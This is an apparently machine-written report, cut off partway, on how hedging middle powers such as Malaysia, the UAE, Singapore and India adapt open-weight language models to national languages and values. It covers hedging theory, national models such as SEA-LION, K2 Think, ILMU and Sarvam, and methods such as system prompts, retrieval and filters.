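# How hedging middle powers adapt open-weight AI models to national values

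## Background: middle powers, hedging and open-weight models

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters other people can download, run and modify. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Singapore and India all want AI that reflects their own languages, laws and norms, and many of their national models started as open-weight models from American, Chinese or French companies. Starting that way costs far less than building from nothing, but the resulting model may keep some behaviour from the foreign developer's training. The United States and China are competing to supply the world's AI. The four governments deal with both and would rather not depend wholly on either, a posture that scholars of international relations call hedging.

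### Middle powers and hedging

Scholars have no agreed test for a middle power, but the term roughly means a state that has more influence than a small one and still cannot change the course of world politics by itself. One approach is to add up resources and influence. Patton and Sato (2025), in *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report*, score 27 countries and territories on 131 indicators for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, and class those from 10 up to 40 points as middle powers. Singapore scored 26.8 and Malaysia 20.5. India, at 40.0, had just crossed into the major-power class. In the 2026 edition, India has 40.5 points, still far below China's 73.6, according to Free Press Journal's *Asia Power Index 2026* (2026). The UAE is outside the region the index covers.

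The other approach defines middle powers by their conduct. Kuik (2026), in *Actively Choosing Not to Choose*, reserves the term for states that can launch their own initiative, win partners who help turn it into a standing institution, and achieve regional or wider results with it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists middle powers with AI in mind, including India, Singapore and the UAE but not Malaysia. So India is a middle power only by some definitions, and the four countries form a loose group, but none of them can set the terms on which advanced AI reaches it.

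The word hedging comes from betting and finance, where it means insuring a main transaction with a smaller one on the opposite side. In international relations theory, the older alternatives to hedging are balancing, which means building up arms and allies against a strong power, and bandwagoning, which means siding with that power. The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* describes Evelyn Goh's 2005 definition of hedging as one of the most widely used. Her definition covers states that cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality and so look for a middle position that lets them avoid openly choosing.

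*Light or Heavy Hedging* (Kuik and Rozman, 2020) sets two conditions for hedging: a state must refuse to take sides, and it must pursue policies that counteract each other, so that it keeps its gains in good times and has something to fall back on in bad ones. A state that pursues only the profitable policies, or only the protective ones, is not hedging. A hedging state sells as much as it can to a rising power while cultivating other customers. It joins that power in regional forums and brings the power's competitors into the same forums. It may cooperate with the rising power on selected issues while buying weapons and training with another country's navy.

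Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) found that scholars still disagree deeply about what hedging means. Some treat it as a position between two powers, others as a mix of economic engagement and security insurance. For AI policy, it is enough to say that a hedging state keeps useful ties with rival great powers so that it neither depends on nor commits fully to either.

Alliance is the related concept easiest to distinguish from hedging, because allies make a binding promise to defend each other. Kuik places alignment a step below alliance, as a relationship between two states that have largely convergent interests, consult regularly and coordinate enough to work together, but have made no such promise. A hedging state can have several alignments at once.

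Cold War non-alignment is closer to hedging and more often confused with it. Non-aligned governments refused to join either the American or the Soviet bloc, and could do so largely by declaration. Kuik and Rozman do not count that refusal alone as hedging, because it lacks the counteracting policies. In his later paper Kuik treats non-alignment as a hedging state's goal and "multi-alignment", the active pursuit of ties with all the major powers, as its means. Neutrality can also be passive or active, and a neutral state may still take positions on issues such as sovereignty without taking a side. Declarations are a poor guide to which of these policies a state follows. The founding members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) proclaimed a zone of peace, freedom and neutrality in Kuala Lumpur in 1971, when all of them were still aligned with the United States or another Western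 power.

Small states hedge because picking a side risks being drawn into a patron's wars, or being abandoned when the patron loses interest. Kuik argues that such states will not pick a side until they have both an unambiguous threat and reliable allied support. In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) adds that the international setting largely explains when states start or stop hedging, while domestic politics explains why they hedge so differently.

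### Four countries, four kinds of hedge

Singapore is the smallest of the four and the richest per person. The People's Action Party has governed it since 1959. Singapore has close military ties to the United States. The Asan Forum lists a naval base, opened in 2001, that can berth American aircraft carriers, and a strategic framework agreement from 2005. But Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States, and in 2003 it turned down the status of "major non-NATO ally", partly to avoid antagonising China. It has no territorial dispute with China and maintains working relations with Beijing.

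Malaysia is a middle-income parliamentary monarchy with a Muslim majority. It relied on an alliance for the first 14 years after independence in 1957, then moved to non-alignment and "equidistance" (Kuik 2024). It offers American forces port calls and jungle training but says little about it. In September 2015 it held what was then the largest bilateral military exercise between China and an ASEAN country, despite a maritime dispute with Beijing. Under Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister since 2022, Malaysia has sought membership of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, according to the Lowy Institute's *Southeast Asia’s winners and losers*.

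India is by far the largest of the four and the poorest per person, a parliamentary democracy with nuclear weapons and a disputed border with China. In the mid-2010s Daniel Twining, whose chapter Kuik and Rozman introduce, classed India as a heavy hedger against China, one that traded more with Beijing while competing with it militarily, and leaned towards Washington without an alliance. That judgement is a decade old, but it explains why India's hedging starts from rivalry with China rather than, as in Malaysia, from a wish to annoy neither power.

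The UAE, a wealthy federation of monarchies, is a doubtful case of hedging. Chatham House says it has picked a side. The country will host the first foreign site of Stargate, the data-centre project of the American company OpenAI, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, and it has a formal AI partnership with the US government. In other fields it has done more to avoid aligning with one side. It joined BRICS in 2024 and, with Singapore, New Zealand and Switzerland, co-founded a trade partnership of small and medium-sized economies. A state can hedge much more heavily in one domain than in another, as Kuik and Rozman observed of South Korea, which hedged lightly against China in economics and heavily in security. The UAE's foreign policy as a whole qualifies it as a hedger, but its approach to computing does so much less clearly.

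Opinion in Southeast Asia gives hedging some support. In the State of Southeast Asia 2026 survey, summarised in Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia*, more respondents worried about Chinese influence than welcomed it, and the same was now true of American influence. But each country mostly hedges alone rather than acting collectively. According to the Lowy Institute's *Making the “middle power moment” matter*, the idea of a "middle power moment", which a speech by the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney set off in early 2026, "remains largely rhetorical".

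### Weights and how developers set them

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The numbers that determine these probabilities are called weights, or parameters, and a mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. Weights are ordinary data, and at two bytes each, 70 billion of them take up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes expensive chips.

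In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, developers feed the model trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the token that came next. For a text x₁ … x_T, training lowers the sum over t of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the model assigns with its current weights. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so poor predictions cause most of the change. Grammar and most factual knowledge come from this stage. A language that makes up very little of the text gets very few of the corrections, which is one reason models tend to be weaker in Malay or Tamil than in English.

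A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. They first train it on example answers, using much the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Post-training largely determines a model's tone, how it handles political questions and whether it refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

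Pretraining and post-training both change the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can continue either stage. Training a published model (the source model) on a large new body of regional text is called continued pretraining, while training it on local example answers is post-training. Both produce a derivative model.

### A download compared with a rented model

Most people use AI as a service. The company keeps the model's weights on its own computers, and customers send text through a website or programming interface and get text back. The company can change the model overnight, record what customers send, refuse a customer, or switch the service off for a whole country. Some companies let customers do limited extra training on the company's machines and under its rules.

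Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it offline on their own hardware, retrain it, merge it with another model or examine its inner workings, and the developer cannot shut off that copy. But they have to find their own chips and engineers. The licence may restrict some uses, and the developer can publish the next version on stricter terms or not at all. Users also don't usually get the training data, so they cannot check what the model learned from or repeat the pretraining with different choices. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate term than "open source" for these models. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* notes that the American company Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source without releasing the full data and code, which limits how much assurance a buyer in a critical sector can get.

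Safeguards are the behaviours and filters meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Some are in the model's weights, mainly the refusals learned in post-training. The rest are part of the service and include a guard model (a separate model that screens requests or answers), staff who watch for misuse, and the power to close an account. A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards in its weights, so whoever adapts it has to rebuild the others or do without them. Further training can also weaken the refusals, even when nobody intends it, because they are a product of training.

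Governments can press a company to change a model it hosts. In late December 2025, Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a feature that let users make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok within weeks and lifted the bans once xAI had added new restrictions, according to Fulcrum. The bans put pressure on a company that could change the service for all its users. When copies of an open-weight model are on thousands of private machines, governments have no company to press that can change them all.

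### Why governments want models of their own

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to control some or all of the computing, models and data its country relies on. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. By this definition, skills matter as much as ownership.

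Governments most readily give language and culture as their reasons. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in Bangkok that countries must own model development if models are to reflect their "languages, cultures, and values" (quoted by Fulcrum). Singapore had already announced a "strategic need" for its own language models in December 2023. In India, the case rests heavily on public services, because welfare and farming advice must reach people in many languages.

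The word "values" in that declaration is ambiguous. Chatham House found that national strategies use it for anything from the public good to ideas about political organisation and rights. It found that non-democracies also worry about what foreign models might tell their citizens and how that could affect public order. The norms a model is meant to reflect may come from the state, a religious authority or surveys of the public, and these sources may conflict.

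Control of data is a more concrete motive. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even data stored abroad. China requires companies that store data within its jurisdiction to give the state access. A government that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids sending its citizens' records to companies covered by these laws, whichever country the weights came from.

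Middle powers also fear being cut off. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked access to Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance written with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that foreign observers reacted less to the model's dangers than to the discovery that Washington had a "kill switch". The memo predicts that countries will seek guaranteed access to foreign models and chips while building a reserve at home, often out of modified foreign open models. This nearly fits the textbook definition of hedging, in which a cheaper second transaction protects against the failure of a profitable main one. Chatham House lists such hedging as one of four strategies for middle powers, alongside specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower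 and sharing sovereignty with other countries.

Open weights serve some of these motives better than others. They work well for language, because the adapter can add the missing text, and for data control. If access is cut off, however, a country keeps only the models it has already downloaded. Belli lists eight layers that AI sovereignty depends on, including models, energy, computing capacity and education, and considers self-sufficiency in all of them impossible for most countries. The Stanford memo adds that the value of a home-built reserve depends on which tasks "good enough" AI can handle and which need the most advanced systems, a distinction that many governments have yet to draw. It also reports that debates about sovereignty mainly concern dependence and have rarely covered large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Yet the original developer's safeguards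 are meant to limit those dangers, and a government or company that adapts a model takes over responsibility for limiting them.

Four questions follow. How do engineers adapt a foreign model for a country, and whose values does the adapted model express? Which of the source model's political positions and safeguards remain after adaptation? Who checks the result, and with what authority? Can a country avoid siding with the United States or China when most chips and many model weights come from one or the other?

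## What Malaysia, the UAE, Singapore and India have built

### Where national models start

The Sovereign AI Index is the fullest count of national AI projects. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched it in April 2026, and it covers governments other than the US and China's. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the CNAS paper that presents the data, counts a project only if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data. The index may therefore omit a model that a company funds itself, even if the company markets it as the national model.

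*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) breaks down the model projects in the Index, which Chavez co-authored. As of January 2026, the Index held 139 projects, of which 50 were language models. Forty of the 50 disclosed their approach: 17 teams trained from scratch, 19 started from an open-weight source model and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used a source model named 36 sources in total, because several used more than one. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the 36, with Meta's Llama accounting for 14, Google's Gemma family for 6 and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for 3. The French company Mistral supplied 7, and the Qwen family from China's Alibaba accounted for 5.

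Qwen went from no national projects to five in 2025, a faster rise than Chavez's timeline suggests. Chavez dates Qwen's first appearance to late 2023, when Singapore launched its SEA-LION project, but the first SEA-LION model had no source model, and the first large version built on Qwen came in November 2025. The other four Qwen projects, two in Thailand and one each in the UAE and Uganda, also date from 2025. Chavez calculates that at one new project every three months, Chinese weights could underlie roughly a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027, provided that Alibaba keeps publishing them.

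By mid-2026 the Index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Llama was still the most common source model, with Mistral and Gemma tied for second, and three-fifths of the foreign sources were American. But Llama's lead looks less secure in the detailed figures, where it appeared in 14 of the 25 projects that named a source in June, the same number as in January.

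More teams are training models from scratch. The CNAS Index shows 21 such projects, more than double the number at the end of 2024. That is about a third of the roughly 63 model projects in the Index, although CNAS's August essay puts the share at about 40%. CNAS attributes the growth to governments' worry that foreign suppliers might cut them off.

Both approaches appear among the main models of the four countries, and several builders have moved from one to the other.

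| Model | Builder | Source model | Parameters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | none | 40 billion | 2023 |
| Jais | Inception (G42) and partners, UAE | none | 13 billion | 2023 |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42, UAE | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | September 2025 |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI, UAE | K2-V2, its own | 70 billion | January 2026 |
| SEA-LION v1 | AI Singapore | none | 3 and 7 billion | December 2023 |
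| Qwen-SEA-LION v4 | AI Singapore | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | November 2025 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4.5 | AI Singapore | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | May 2026 |
| ILMU | YTL AI Labs, Malaysia | none, according to its makers | – | August 2025 |
| NurAI | Zetrix AI, Malaysia | DeepSeek V3, reportedly | – | August 2025 |
| Sarvam-M | Sarvam AI, India | Mistral Small | 24 billion | May 2025 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam AI, India | none | 105 billion | February 2026 |
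| Param2 | BharatGen, India | none | 17 billion | February 2026 |

### Singapore

AI Singapore, a national research programme at the National University of Singapore, built SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) with state funding. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, describes a S$70 million initiative, planned for two years, that also covers MERaLiON, a speech model.

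AI Singapore first trained its own model from scratch. The first version, released in December 2023, used about a trillion tokens of text in 11 languages and a token vocabulary designed for them. Within eight months, AI Singapore dropped this approach and built a second version on Llama 3. AI Singapore (2024) explained that continued pretraining of good open models "might be more sustainable over the longer-run". The second version needed at most 50 billion tokens of regional text, about a twentieth as much as the first. By AI Singapore's account, it beat the original Llama 3 on regional tasks and kept Llama 3's general ability.

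Later versions were built on models from more suppliers. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a third generation with one model based on Llama and another on Gemma. For the fourth, AI Singapore adapted Google's Gemma 3 27B. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the team trained it on Google's cloud, and Google engineers helped tune the software. A version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B followed in November 2025.

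TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that last step as Singapore moving its national model from Meta's Llama family to Alibaba's Qwen. The fourth generation has no Llama version, but Qwen is only one of its bases. *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, from AI Singapore, lists Gemma and Qwen versions, plus a small one built on Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained from scratch. Version 4.5, released in May 2026, also came in both Qwen and Gemma editions. Users were still downloading the version based on Gemma, an American model. Around mid-2026, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed about 1,300 recent downloads each for the large Qwen and large Gemma versions.

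*What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* quotes Mark Pereira, who runs partnerships for the project, describing this as a "multi-architectural strategy" that the team meant to expand. The strategy closely resembles hedging, because AI Singapore builds on models from both Google and Alibaba, and if one company stops publishing weights, it already has a working version based on the other's. Switching still costs money, because engineers have to repeat the training on each new source model. But AI Singapore can reuse the parts it controls, which are the regional text, the example answers, the tests and the engineers' experience.

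According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025), Alibaba provided technical support for post-training as well as the source model for the Qwen versions, while AI Singapore handled regional data, optimisation and evaluation. Alibaba says the additional training used more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore's own list classes this version as supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on example answers, and lists others, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma version, as continued pretraining. The two accounts may describe the same work differently, but they leave it unclear how much AI Singapore changed the model.

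The dependence is easier to see in version 4.5. AI Singapore started from Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a larger model, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a technique called distillation. It then merged models. Both Qwen models were Chinese, though the regional training set was Singapore's.

Where it can, AI Singapore publishes its models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The source model's licence sometimes prevents this. Llama's licence restricts some commercial uses, and Gemma versions may carry Google's terms. The Qwen-based version 4.5 has the MIT licence, so the Chinese source model left Singapore with fewer licensing restrictions than some American ones did.

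SEA-LION's usage is harder to establish. Malay Mail (2025) reported about 235,000 downloads by May 2025. Thirteen months later the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said there had been more than 200,000, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Her figure is probably old or cautious, but it can't show growth, and downloads are a poor measure of use anyway. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, reports over 60 deployments in health care, education, finance and the public sector. When MP He Ting Ru asked in February 2026 which metrics the government used to judge the programme, MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, gave none. It named two users, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Indonesian technology group GoTo, and stressed the skills local engineers had gained.

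GoTo is the best-documented case. It adapted Singapore's SEA-LION to make Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model that helps its ride-hailing and delivery app Gojek understand Indonesian. Chavez lists Sahabat-AI among the models that started from Llama, which is also correct because SEA-LION was itself adapted from that American model. GoTo's chief data officer, Ofir Shalev, said the company adapted an existing model because training from scratch is "often prohibitively expensive".

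The Singapore government uses American AI services alongside SEA-LION, the national model. Two public agencies worked with OpenAI to develop Chat.Gov.SG, the chatbot that guides citizens to public schemes.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE started earlier and with more money. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon from scratch. It released a version with 40 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and a version with 180 billion followed later that year. Also in 2023, Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, released Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters, which it built with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and Cerebras, an American chip company. In 2024 the Jais team released models adapted from Llama 2 as well as models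 trained from scratch.

K2 Think shows the choice most clearly, because its makers replaced a foreign source model with their own within five months. MBZUAI and G42 released the first version in September 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and it was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Chavez points out that this flagship Emirati model on Chinese weights appeared only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, the American-backed data centre. This is a notable exception for a country that Chatham House thinks has already sided with Washington, and it shows that a country can align with the United States on chips without doing so on models.

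In December 2025 MBZUAI published K2-V2, which it had trained from scratch. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model outperforms Qwen2.5-72B and comes close to Qwen3-235B. That is a solid result for a university, but Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-72B some 15 months earlier, which shows the distance to the leaders. K2-V2 stands out more for its openness than for its scores. MBZUAI released the full training data and history as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on and could in principle repeat the work.

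The new K2 Think followed in January 2026, built on K2-V2 and with 70 billion parameters, up from 32 billion. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes the last stage of training, in which the team used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This took about 200 updates with responses of up to 32,000 tokens, then another 50 with responses of up to 64,000. The team had used the same basic method for the first K2 Think, so most of that model's knowledge came from Alibaba's pretraining, and the Emirati training added comparatively little.

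MBZUAI's comparison of the versions gives a rough idea of how replacing Alibaba's model with its own affected performance. Before the reasoning stage, K2-V2 came nearly level with the first K2 Think, and the finished V2 beat it. Because the new model is more than twice as large, the comparison does not show that Emirati pretraining matches Alibaba's at equal size, but it does show that a university with enough money and chips could replace a Chinese source model without making its product worse.

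MBZUAI calls K2 Think V2 "100% sovereign", from pretraining to post-training, and says it used only data that its own institute had curated. Some of that data came from abroad. According to the same post, the team added science questions from Nemotron, a dataset published by the American chip designer Nvidia. MBZUAI (2026) announced the "fully sovereign" system jointly with G42 and Cerebras, an American hardware company. Neither fact is a serious concern, and using foreign questions from a dataset anyone can read is a much milder dependence than using foreign weights with undisclosed training data.

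The claim of openness has better support than the claim of sovereignty. The European Open Source AI Index lists public locations for K2 Think V2's weights, training code and data. MBZUAI reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored the model joint first on its own openness index. The CNAS Index still includes the UAE among the countries with a Qwen-based project, which is correct for the 2025 release but out of date for K2 Think V2.

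### Malaysia

Malaysia's two best-known models come from private companies, and the public evidence about how they were made is much weaker. YTL AI Labs, part of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, launched ILMU in August 2025 as a model for Malay and other languages Malaysians use. The company says it trained ILMU from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, calls the model "fully homegrown" and says it outperformed global models on Malay-language benchmarks.

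YTL's claim that it trained ILMU from scratch rests on the company's word. Calling the model "homegrown" doesn't prove it, and neither do benchmark results, since a well-adapted Qwen or Llama could also do very well in Malay. Proving it would take a technical report that gives the amount of text, the hardware and the training history, like the one MBZUAI published for K2-V2. Open weights would also help, because a derivative model's weights usually stay measurably close to those of its source, and outside researchers could check for that resemblance. YTL has kept ILMU's weights closed. The claim may well be true, since one estimate puts the cost of such a model at $8 million to $14 million, which a conglomerate could afford.

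The Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched NurAI the same month, presenting it as an assistant aligned with Islamic law for Muslims in Malaysia and abroad. According to press reports, it is based on DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If so, NurAI started with weights trained under Chinese rules on political content. Researchers have since tested how much those rules still influence its answers.

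Lu and colleagues count a private company's model as part of a government's effort only where the state has enough contractual, regulatory or strategic leverage to put national objectives first. AI Singapore and MBZUAI easily meet that condition. Whether ILMU and NurAI meet it depends on what Malaysia's government can demand of YTL and Zetrix, since a model can be Malaysian in every technical respect without the state having any say over it. Part of Malaysia's public effort is regional. CNAS recorded a new project in the state of Sarawak in the first half of 2026.

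### India

India has 11 projects in the CNAS Index, more than any other country, and has moved furthest from adapting existing models towards training its own from scratch. Its first notable models were adaptations. Lu and colleagues mention Airavata, a Hindi model from the research group AI4Bharat, as an example of local development. Airavata was adapted from OpenHathi, which the Indian start-up Sarvam AI had adapted from Llama 2, so, like Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, it is an adaptation of an already adapted model.

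Sarvam has since alternated between training its own models and adapting foreign ones. In 2024 it trained Sarvam-1, a small model for major Indian languages, from scratch. In April 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission, which gives selected companies subsidised access to chips, chose Sarvam to build a national model. The following month Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model built on Mistral Small, a French model with an Apache 2.0 licence. Sarvam openly named the source. Even so, many people had not expected the company chosen to build India's national model to release a French model with Indian post-training.

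At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Sarvam presented models that were not based on a foreign model. The larger has 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium of Indian universities, presented Param2 at the same event. Chavez lists BharatGen among the projects that train from scratch and release open weights. Soket AI Labs, which planned an open model with 120 billion parameters, was also among the start-ups that the IndiaAI Mission selected in 2025. CNAS names only Sarvam's models and Param2 as those showcased in Delhi.

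India can afford this better than Malaysia or Singapore, and its languages give it a stronger reason to do it. A model for India's 22 official languages could serve hundreds of millions of people whom English-centred models serve poorly. The government has also backed computing and models together. CNAS lists India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes for computing, models and data.

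Singapore switched from pretraining its own models to building on other companies' weights in 2024, while Sarvam in India and MBZUAI in the UAE moved in the opposite direction in 2025 and 2026. The difference probably has more to do with resources than principle. AI Singapore serves many small language communities on a modest budget and depends on no single supplier. India and the UAE have more money, and both value the ability to train a large model for its own sake.

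### Training from scratch compared with adapting

Lu and colleagues classify both approaches as "building", as opposed to buying access to a commercial service. They describe a middle option, where a government licenses a proprietary model and post-trains it itself, or connects a purchased model to a private database. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with AI Singapore, and the group draws partly on its own experience with SEA-LION and Apertus.

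Cost estimates vary with what they include. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which examines Brazil and Mexico, puts a "usable" national model at $8 million to $14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $19 million to $32 million on the older A100. The most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. At the lower figures, Shalev's "prohibitively expensive" sounds exaggerated for a government, if not for a company. But a country also has to pay for data, staff and failed experiments, and it has to keep paying if it wants to stay current. Singapore's S$70 million, about US$51 million, had to cover two model families and the training of researchers.

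Adapting an open-weight model takes far less computing than training one of the same size from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the larger of AI Singapore's first models, with 7 billion parameters and 980 billion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²². Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for the Qwen version, takes about 2 × 10²². So AI Singapore could adapt a model more than four times as large with roughly half the computing. It got the benefit of Alibaba's pretraining for free. That pretraining, on 36 trillion tokens, would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 360 times as many as the adaptation.

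The same arithmetic also explains why adaptation gives less control over a model's contents. By Alibaba's figure, the Southeast Asian text added in Singapore is less than 0.3% of the text the model learned from. Later training counts for more per token than earlier training, so this share doesn't measure influence, but it does show how much of the training took place elsewhere. Lu and colleagues write that training from scratch lets a government control every part of the process, including the values and knowledge that go into the model. A government that adapts an existing model fully controls the finished weights and where they run, but not what went into the source model.

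A country that adapts an open-weight model also relies on another developer to publish the next one. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said that its new Muse Spark model is "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, and Chavez sees signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed too. AI Singapore could keep using the Qwen weights it has, but they would fall behind newer models. A country that trains from scratch avoids this risk but still depends on imported chips. CNAS found that Nvidia supplies 45% of all the infrastructure projects in its Index.

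Countries can get a more capable model by adapting an existing one than by training their own from scratch. CNAS judges that every national model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Parameter count is a crude measure of capability, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Alibaba reported that AI Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION v4 ranked first among open models with under 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages, although AI Singapore also designed the test.

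Narrow jobs may not require a frontier model. The Swiss canton of Ticino further trained Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result did better than Meta's Llama Scout. A canton that cannot send those documents to a foreign company benefits more from a modest model on its own machines than from a more capable one hosted abroad. However, an adapted Llama or Qwen could run on the same machines, so the example supports local control more than it supports training from scratch.

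The word "sovereign" does little to distinguish these cases. CNAS finds that most countries with model projects understand sovereignty as being able to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's interface or licence terms. The Qwen-based versions of SEA-LION and K2 Think meet that standard. A stricter standard would require that no foreign company trained the weights. K2 Think V2, the original Falcon and Jais, and the newer Indian models meet it, and so does ILMU if its makers' account is right. None of them would meet a standard that also required domestic chips. MBZUAI could already run and modify the Qwen-based K2 Think as it liked, so by training K2-V2 it mainly gained a full record of its model's training data and a base model whose updates did not depend on Alibaba.

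## How national values are put into a model

Adapting a model to a country's languages is separate from adapting it to the country's values, and most published recipes describe the language work. A model can write fluent Malay and still give the same advice about inheritance or marriage that it would give in English. Some methods add text or checks around an unchanged model, and others change its weights. Methods also differ in whether they change the model's knowledge, its style or its judgement, meaning which answer it favours on a contested question.

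### Methods that leave the weights alone

The simplest method is a written instruction. An operator puts a fixed text, called a system prompt, before each user's message, and the model answers based on both. An operator in Malaysia could use it to set a polite form of address, or to make the model refer questions about divorce to a religious court. In operation, this only adds perhaps a few hundred tokens of processing per request. Instructions work well for style, and for judgement when the model already knows enough to follow them, but they add almost no knowledge.

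*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests legal reasoning with 718 items drawn from 38 texts, which span 1,200 years and seven schools of Islamic law. It tested nine leading models, both with the bare question and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The models lacked the legal knowledge needed for reliable use, and standard prompting did not make up for it. Telling a model to follow the Shafi'i school, the main one in Malaysia, does not give it the school's rulings. A model that lacks this knowledge may produce a made-up ruling in a respectful tone, which could mislead a user more than an obviously foreign answer would.

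Search over approved documents fills part of that gap. A program finds relevant passages in a collection that the operator has chosen and adds them to the prompt. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that works this way and has handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages since June 2023. The model searches the Qur'an, collections of hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds), an encyclopedia of jurisprudence and works of Qur'anic commentary, then answers only from the results and cites them. The system prompt contains the project's editorial and theological policy. Values therefore enter through the choice of texts and the writing of the policy. Critics can read the texts and the policy, and the operator can change the collection or the policy in an afternoon, neither of which is possible with a model's weights.

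Zetrix AI and INCEIF University are using Malaysia's NurAI to build Islamic finance assistants that will search the university's approved research databases, according to The Star's *Zetrix AI, INCEIF University develop Islamic finance AI agents built on NurAI* (2026).

A model that can search for facts still has to use them well. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) compared Ansari with the Qatari model Fanar and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o in a pilot study. GPT-4o scored 3.93 out of 5 for Islamic accuracy, Ansari 3.68 and Fanar 2.76, and they ranked in the same order for citations. Ansari did best in side-by-side comparisons of qualities such as tone and depth, winning 116 of 200. AI agents rather than scholars did the scoring, so the narrow gap between GPT-4o and Ansari means little. Fanar's much lower score is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a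 model built in a Muslim country is not automatically more accurate about Islam than an American one.

Operators can also put a filter outside the model to check each request before the model receives it, or each answer before the user sees it. The filter may be a list of banned terms or a guard model trained on labelled examples. Using a guard model means running a second, usually smaller, model for each request. A filter changes what users see but not the model's knowledge, style or judgement. It suits a fixed prohibition, such as a legal ban on some kind of speech, but it cannot teach the model to give a better answer. NurAI seems to use something similar, since Zetrix's *Artificial Intelligence, Reimagined for Faith* advertises "content filtering" that steers conversations towards beneficial topics.

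### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as the original pretraining:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

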